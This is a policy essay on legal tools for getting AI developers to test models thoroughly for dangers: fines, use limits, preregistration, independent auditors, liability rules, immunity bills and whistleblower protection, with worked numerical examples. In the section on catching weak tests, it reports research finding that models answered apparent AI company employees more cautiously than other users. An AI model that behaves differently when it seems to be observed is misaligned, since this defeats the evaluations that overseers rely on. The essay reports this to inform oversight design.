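Suppose an AI developer is deciding how thoroughly to test a new model for dangerous hacking ability. A strong test costs $1 million and gives the developer knowledge worth $3 million, mostly because engineers can fix what it finds. It also has a 20% chance of a bad result, which would cost the developer $20 million in lawsuits, fines and lost customers once it became public. The expected cost of exposure is $4 million, so the developer loses $2 million on average by running the test. A weak test costs $200,000, gives knowledge worth $500,000 and has only a 5% chance of a bad result, for an average loss of $700,000. Since the developer expects to lose money on either test, it runs neither.

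If the government fines developers $3 million for not testing, this developer will choose the weak test. A bigger fine won't change that, because the weak test still costs it $1.3 million less than the strong one.

If there is no fine and the law cuts the cost of a bad result to $5 million, for instance by keeping the report out of court, the developer gains an average of $1 million from the strong test and $50,000 from the weak one. It therefore chooses the strong test without being ordered to. With these numbers, it would do so whenever a bad result cost less than $10 million.

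A duty to test therefore needs a quality standard, and a use limit can help motivate firms to meet it. But a use limit removes only the legal part of the $20 million. If lost customers account for more than half of the total and the result is likely to leak, protection from lawsuits won't be enough to motivate firms to test well.

### Telling developers which tests to run

The regulator could decide which tests count. If only the strong test satisfies the duty, a $3 million fine is enough, because the developer would rather lose $2 million by testing than $3 million by refusing.

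Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made testing one of five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the most advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a model's release or internal use, but only through a well-defined process (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026).

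The clarity of release criteria also affects developers' incentive to test. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing model releases on "unspecified criteria" (ARI (2026)). A developer that can't tell which result will block a release has a reason to produce as few results as possible.

Writing the standard is the hard part. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes current practice as thin, with many assessments relying on static benchmarks, internal demonstrations or short tests that reveal little about real use. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal for a federal law gave much more detail on overriding state laws than on measurement methods or danger thresholds. A fixed test also goes out of date quickly, and a developer can train a model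 to do well on it.

A regulator can avoid some of this by specifying how much effort developers must put into testing instead of which questions they must answer. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes outside testing, cites OpenAI's guidance that a model's performance depends on the tools, memory and budget the evaluator gives it. A rule could therefore require developers to give a model at least as many tools and attempts when testing it for dangers as when advertising its abilities. That standard would rise as models improved, but it wouldn't specify which harms to look for, so some of the required effort would have to go into open-ended research.

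### Registering evaluations in advance

Developers could also register an evaluation before running it, as drug companies do with trials. The entry would describe the test, the number of attempts and the result that would count as dangerous. Suppose a model fails a safety test 60% of the time. A developer that runs the test five times has a 92% chance of getting at least one pass that it can publish. If it has to register a single run and report the outcome, its chance of a pass is 40%.

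*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar recommendation, that developers document a model's intended capabilities and risks before training it. Amodei wants a risk assessment each time a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally. That would be a convenient time to register the tests.

Registration alone could make things worse, because a developer could skip the test and point to its empty record, as in Dahm, González and Porteiro's model of drug trials. AI developers also test models constantly during training, and filing a form for each test would discourage the quick checks that may reveal a problem first. A better rule would have developers register only the tests they will rely on to justify a release, and would make those tests compulsory.

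### Giving outsiders access

A developer can't avoid a bad result by cancelling a test that somebody else controls. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and the later essay would make this compulsory for all frontier companies. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei admitting that, in Anthropic's own lengthy risk reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

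An Illinois law requires large AI companies to have independent audits every year, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). Companies that don't can face penalties of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that (Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). In June 2026, two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that would require audits twice a year. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* compares such audits to financial ones. The public mostly trusts Walmart's reported income because auditors check it, and a duty to report would do much less to create that trust without them.

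Critics doubt that evaluators who work inside a company will stay independent. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, says he has audited about 30 AI companies. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that auditors who join the staff for Friday drinks find it hard to criticise their new friends. Companies may also look for a lenient evaluator. The blog post *The Inspector*, by thesythesis.ai, says that only people who could build a frontier model have the skill to audit one, and most of them presumably work for the developers.

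The point about skill applies mainly to designing new tests. Checking whether a developer ran the tests it promised, with the promised budget, requires good records but much less expertise. To keep developers from shopping around for an evaluator, the regulator could choose one and pay it from a fund that all developers contribute to. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for at least one qualified independent evaluator per developer, and Fathom says Anthropic's full framework includes licensing and pooled funding. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of assurance levels, so that readers can tell what conclusions an audit can support. Without such a scale, audits may become the "checkbox exercises" that a speaker warns about in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*.

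Independent researchers can also test released models, but companies' terms of service often forbid it. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that none of seven leading developers fully protected such work. In *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues propose that companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow the rules for reporting flaws, or suspend their accounts. This could lead developers to do more research of their own, because they gain little by avoiding a finding that outsiders may soon publish. The effect would be weaker for harms that show up only in a company's private user data.

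### Confidential reports

Under a use limit, a developer would give the regulator its full results. The law would bar the regulator from fining the developer for what it reported and bar plaintiffs from obtaining the report. The regulator could still order repairs or delay a release. The environmental audit programmes suggest that firms care more about relief from fines than about secrecy.

US cybersecurity law has a narrow version of this. Laws from 2015 and 2022 protect companies that share certain information about cyberattacks with the Department of Homeland Security. Schwarcz and colleagues point out that plaintiffs suing over an attack may still be able to get the same information. The laws also depend on the company having investigated the attack properly, which it may have avoided doing.

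Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods go further, proposing to keep the investigation confidential but make companies report the facts of every severe attack. The investigation would stay protected even after a company showed its report to an insurer or regulator. Because a company could still choose what to investigate, a more ambitious version would have software or an outside provider automatically save server logs and other evidence, which plaintiffs could obtain in discovery.

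A similar rule could work well after an AI accident. The developer's analysis of what went wrong would stay confidential, but injured people's lawyers would get the logs of what the model did. The rule is harder to apply to a safety evaluation, because the log of results is itself the damaging evidence, and handing it over would remove most of the protection.

Schwarcz and colleagues also decided against protecting work that companies do before an attack. Almost everyone they interviewed said fear of disclosure had little effect on this work, even though attorney-client privilege rarely covers it. That is evidence against giving routine AI tests a use limit. But companies need security checks to run a network safely, while a chatbot developer can easily operate without studying whether its product makes depressed users worse. The case for a use limit is therefore stronger for research that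 a developer could skip without its customers noticing.

### Borrowing from bank supervision

A company that shows a privileged document to a regulator usually loses the privilege against everyone else. Some US courts have allowed selective waiver, which lets the company keep the privilege against others, but most have rejected it. Congress made an exception for banks in 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), which lets a bank give privileged material to its supervisor and still withhold it from others. For example, shareholders who sue a bank can't demand a lawyer's memo about its bad loans just because an examiner has read it.

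Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent for putting evaluators inside AI companies. But Anthropic's plan allows the company to redact legally privileged material from what its evaluators publish. Chiodo told Krywko that if a company reserved a right to redact at the outset, the effort had already failed. A statute like the one for banks would at least remove one reason for keeping privileged material from the evaluators themselves. It would have to cover licensed private evaluators as well as government agencies.

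Plaintiffs could fairly complain that selective waiver would let a company show a study to a friendly agency and hide it from the people the company had hurt. Defenders can reply that the plaintiffs wouldn't have seen a privileged study anyway, and that now the regulator has. That reply is weaker if selective waiver, which covers only privileged material, leads companies to run more of their safety research through lawyers. A use limit that covered any qualifying test, whoever commissioned it, would avoid giving companies this reason to involve lawyers.

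### Presumptions and records

When someone sues over an untested product, the court would presume that a proper test would have revealed the danger, and the developer would have to prove otherwise. The person suing would not have to show what the missing test would have found. If this presumption cost developers without a strong test an average of $3 million, it would work like a fine for failing to meet a standard of test quality, without requiring inspections.

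In 1997 the law professor Margaret Berger proposed that a company that failed to develop and share important information about a toxic product's risks could be liable without proof that the product caused the plaintiff's illness.

The European Union considered a narrower rule in its AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in 2022 and dropped in 2025. Kierans and colleagues explain that the directive would have let courts order the provider of a high-risk AI system to hand over evidence. If the provider refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care, unless it could show otherwise. This would have penalised firms for withholding evidence but not for failing to create it, so the rule depended on a separate duty to keep records.

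Kierans and colleagues argue that American developers may already have such a duty. US courts can find a company negligent even if its whole industry behaves the same way. In a 1932 case, judges held a tugboat owner responsible for lost cargo because the tug had no working radio, even though few tugs had one. Kierans and colleagues think courts could treat the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST, as a measure of reasonable practice. To follow it, a company would document its decisions about risk and have a plan to halt development of an unacceptably dangerous system. They also want the framework to warn against "strategic overlooking". The term comes from research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, when companies followed formal procedures but avoided uncomfortable knowledge.

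Some argue that good records reduce a careful developer's liability, citing research on nuclear security that drew on judges, lawyers and insurers. But Meta's records increased its liability. Both can be true if records help companies that act on their findings and hurt those that don't. If so, a duty to keep records should mainly worry developers that doubt they will fix the problems they find.

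A presumption could also make a developer pay for harm that its model didn't cause. Letting the developer rebut the presumption reduces that risk, but the developer would have to argue about what a test that nobody ran would have shown, and a judge would have to decide years later what test would have been adequate. A regulator's list of required tests would make that decision easier.

### Strict liability

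A developer that must pay for harm however careful it was can't escape liability by not knowing the risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) describes a model bill that would apply this rule to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The developer would be liable if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, caused $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when only a few companies have the evidence.

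Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion catastrophe. A $10 million test has a 50% chance of finding the flaw, which is then cheap to fix. Testing reduces the developer's expected liability by $50 million, so the test is well worth running. But if the developer has only $1 billion to lose, testing reduces its expected loss by only $5 million, so the developer skips the test.

Compulsory insurance could partly solve the problem of rewarding ignorance, because an insurer that might have to pay would probably ask for tests first. US law caps liability for nuclear accidents at the amount of insurance available to the industry, so victims of a larger accident would not be fully compensated.

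The bill covers only catastrophes, so it would do little for users whom a chatbot harms one at a time. It also leaves existing legal claims in place, so a bad test result could still help plaintiffs win punitive damages. Amodei prefers fault-based liability. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying AI regulations shouldn't protect them from lawsuits.

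### Immunity in return for disclosure

Some bills would give developers that protection. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, which would shield developers from certain civil suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI. To qualify, a developer would have to publish its evaluation methods, performance figures and known limitations, along with the instructions that shape the model's behaviour (VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*). It could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety (LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025*).

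Lummis says the RISE Act "doesn't create blanket immunity" in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025). A doctor who could see a model's error rate might well use the model more carefully. But according to Particle.news' *Lummis Introduces RISE Act to Shield AI Developers From Lawsuits*, a developer would lose its immunity if it didn't update its documents within 30 days of identifying a significant failure. A developer that never identified the failure would not have to update anything.

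Illinois bill SB 3444, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, has a bigger problem of this kind. It would protect developers from liability for critical harms, such as 100 deaths from a biological weapon made with a model's help, if they had published a safety protocol and a report on their tests. OpenAI supported the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*.

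The bill sets no minimum for the tests, and a developer loses immunity only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Since recklessness depends on knowing about the risk, a developer that tests thoroughly, finds a danger and releases the model anyway could be liable, while one that ran a weak test and found nothing would probably be immune. A developer also doesn't have to publish anything if it doesn't "reasonably foresee" a material difference between the new model and one it has already evaluated, and it will foresee fewer differences if it doesn't look for them. The word "reasonably" limits this excuse, but a court would have to decide how much the developer should have foreseen.

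The bill returned to the Illinois Senate's Assignments committee in May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). The legislature passed the law on yearly audits instead.

A better version would protect only developers that had passed a demanding outside test. Axios' *Bill spotlight* describes Fathom's plan, under which companies could volunteer to be certified against a standard of care higher than the industry norm and, in exchange, get protection from some legal risks. A California bill based on the plan, SB 813, stalled. Like other audits, the certification would be only as reliable as the certifier was independent, and if it was too lenient, injured people would bear part of the loss.

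### Protecting employees who speak up

Employees often know when a company has skipped or weakened a test. The Illinois audit law requires large developers to provide anonymous internal channels for safety concerns and to tell employees their rights, according to Greenberg Traurig. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would protect employees who report AI dangers or violations to the government.

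Suppose the developer in the example faces the $3 million fine for not testing and a $5 million fine for deliberately running a weak test. If an employee has a 50% chance of reporting the weak test, that test costs the developer $3.2 million on average. The strong test, at $2 million, is now the cheapest option.

Whistleblowers can also discourage research, because a leaked study is as damaging as one that plaintiffs obtain in court. After internal research leaked in 2021, Meta tightened control of its researchers. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by giving the strongest protection to employees who tell a regulator about skipped or altered tests. Employees who made the findings public would get less protection, though they would still need some way to do so if the regulator ignored them. Even strong protection wouldn't help much at a company that had never hired anyone who wanted to study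 the harm.

### How the options change the developer's choice

The table applies each option to the original example. Each fine, presumption or grant of immunity is worth $3 million to the developer.

| Option | What the developer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for doing no test | Weak test | Any test will do |
| Fine for not running a specified test | Strong test | The regulator must know what to test for |
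| Registration alone | No test | An empty register looks innocent |
| Outside evaluators with guaranteed access | Evaluators run the strong test | They may be too few or too friendly |
| Use limit that cuts the cost of a bad result to $5 million | Strong test | Injured people may lose evidence |
| Selective waiver | Strong test only if privilege already makes it worthwhile | Encourages research through lawyers |
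| Presumption against developers without a strong test | Strong test | Works only if somebody is likely to sue |
| Strict liability | Strong test if a bad result adds less than $10 million to its costs | The developer may be unable to pay |
| Immunity for publishing any test | Weak test | Knowing about a risk can cost a developer its immunity |
| Whistleblower protection, with fines for no test and for weak tests | Strong test | Employees can't report a test that nobody proposed |

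### Catching deliberately weak tests

Several of these options work only if the regulator can recognise a weak test. To do so, it could have an outside evaluator repeat a sample of tests. Suppose a developer reports that a model failed to break into a system in 100 attempts, and the evaluator finds that it succeeds one time in ten. If both used the same methods, the developer had about a 1 in 38,000 chance of getting its result by luck. If the developer had made only one attempt, that chance would be 90%, and the regulator could prove nothing. Requiring a minimum number of attempts therefore improves the test and makes cheating easier to detect.

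An evaluator could also train a dangerous ability into a copy of the model and see whether the developer's testers find it without being told what it is. If they miss it, their test is probably too weak to find a real danger. A regulator could also compare the time and tools a developer gives a model on different tests. If the model gets hours and a full set of tools to earn a high score on a public coding benchmark, but only a few minutes to attempt a cyberattack, the developer should have to explain why.

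These checks can show that a test was weak, but it is harder to prove that the developer weakened it on purpose, because the model's behaviour may have contributed. Krywko reports that in August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, found that models behaved differently depending on who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. A developer could therefore test honestly and still get safer answers than the public would. It would be simpler to penalise developers for falling short of the required effort, whatever their reasons.

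### What injured people and the public could lose

In the example, a use limit saves the developer $15 million, which may include compensation that injured people would otherwise have received. Suppose one model in five has a flaw that will do $30 million of harm to users if nobody fixes it. Without a test, the expected harm is $6 million per model. If users recover a third of that in court, they bear $4 million themselves.

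Now suppose a use limit cuts what users recover to a tenth but persuades the developer to run a strong test, which finds every such flaw. If the developer fixes nothing, users bear $5.4 million. As a group, they are better off only if the developer fixes more than about a quarter of the flaws it finds. Anyone hurt by a flaw the developer knew about and didn't fix is worse off, so lawmakers should end the protection if the developer misses a repair deadline. That gives developers less reassurance about harms they can't fix cheaply, which are the ones users most need to hear about.

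Confidential reports also keep results from outside scientists, who saw a danger in Avandia more clearly than the regulator did. Publicity can also change a company's behaviour. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that disclosing errors and cases of AI acting independently would have an important effect on corporate conduct. One compromise is to give the regulator all results immediately and publish them once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. The developer would still face bad publicity later, but probably less if it could announce the repair at the same time.

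### Forcing a company to describe its own risks

The US First Amendment limits what the government can force companies to say. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government has fairly wide freedom to require factual, uncontroversial information in advertising. It has much less freedom to make a company express an opinion.

That distinction has already mattered in court. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act required online businesses to assess how their services might harm children and to plan how to reduce the risks. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give opinions about whether content was harmful. The assessments would have gone to the state's attorney general on request, not to the public, so keeping assessments confidential doesn't guarantee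 that requiring them is constitutional.

A duty to report how many times a model completed a cyberattack should be easier to defend than a duty to say whether a chatbot's conversations are bad for teenagers. Regulators could ask for the method and the numbers and draw the conclusions themselves. Plaintiffs would also have fewer self-critical statements from developers to quote. But a regulator without its own experts would depend on the developer to interpret the numbers.
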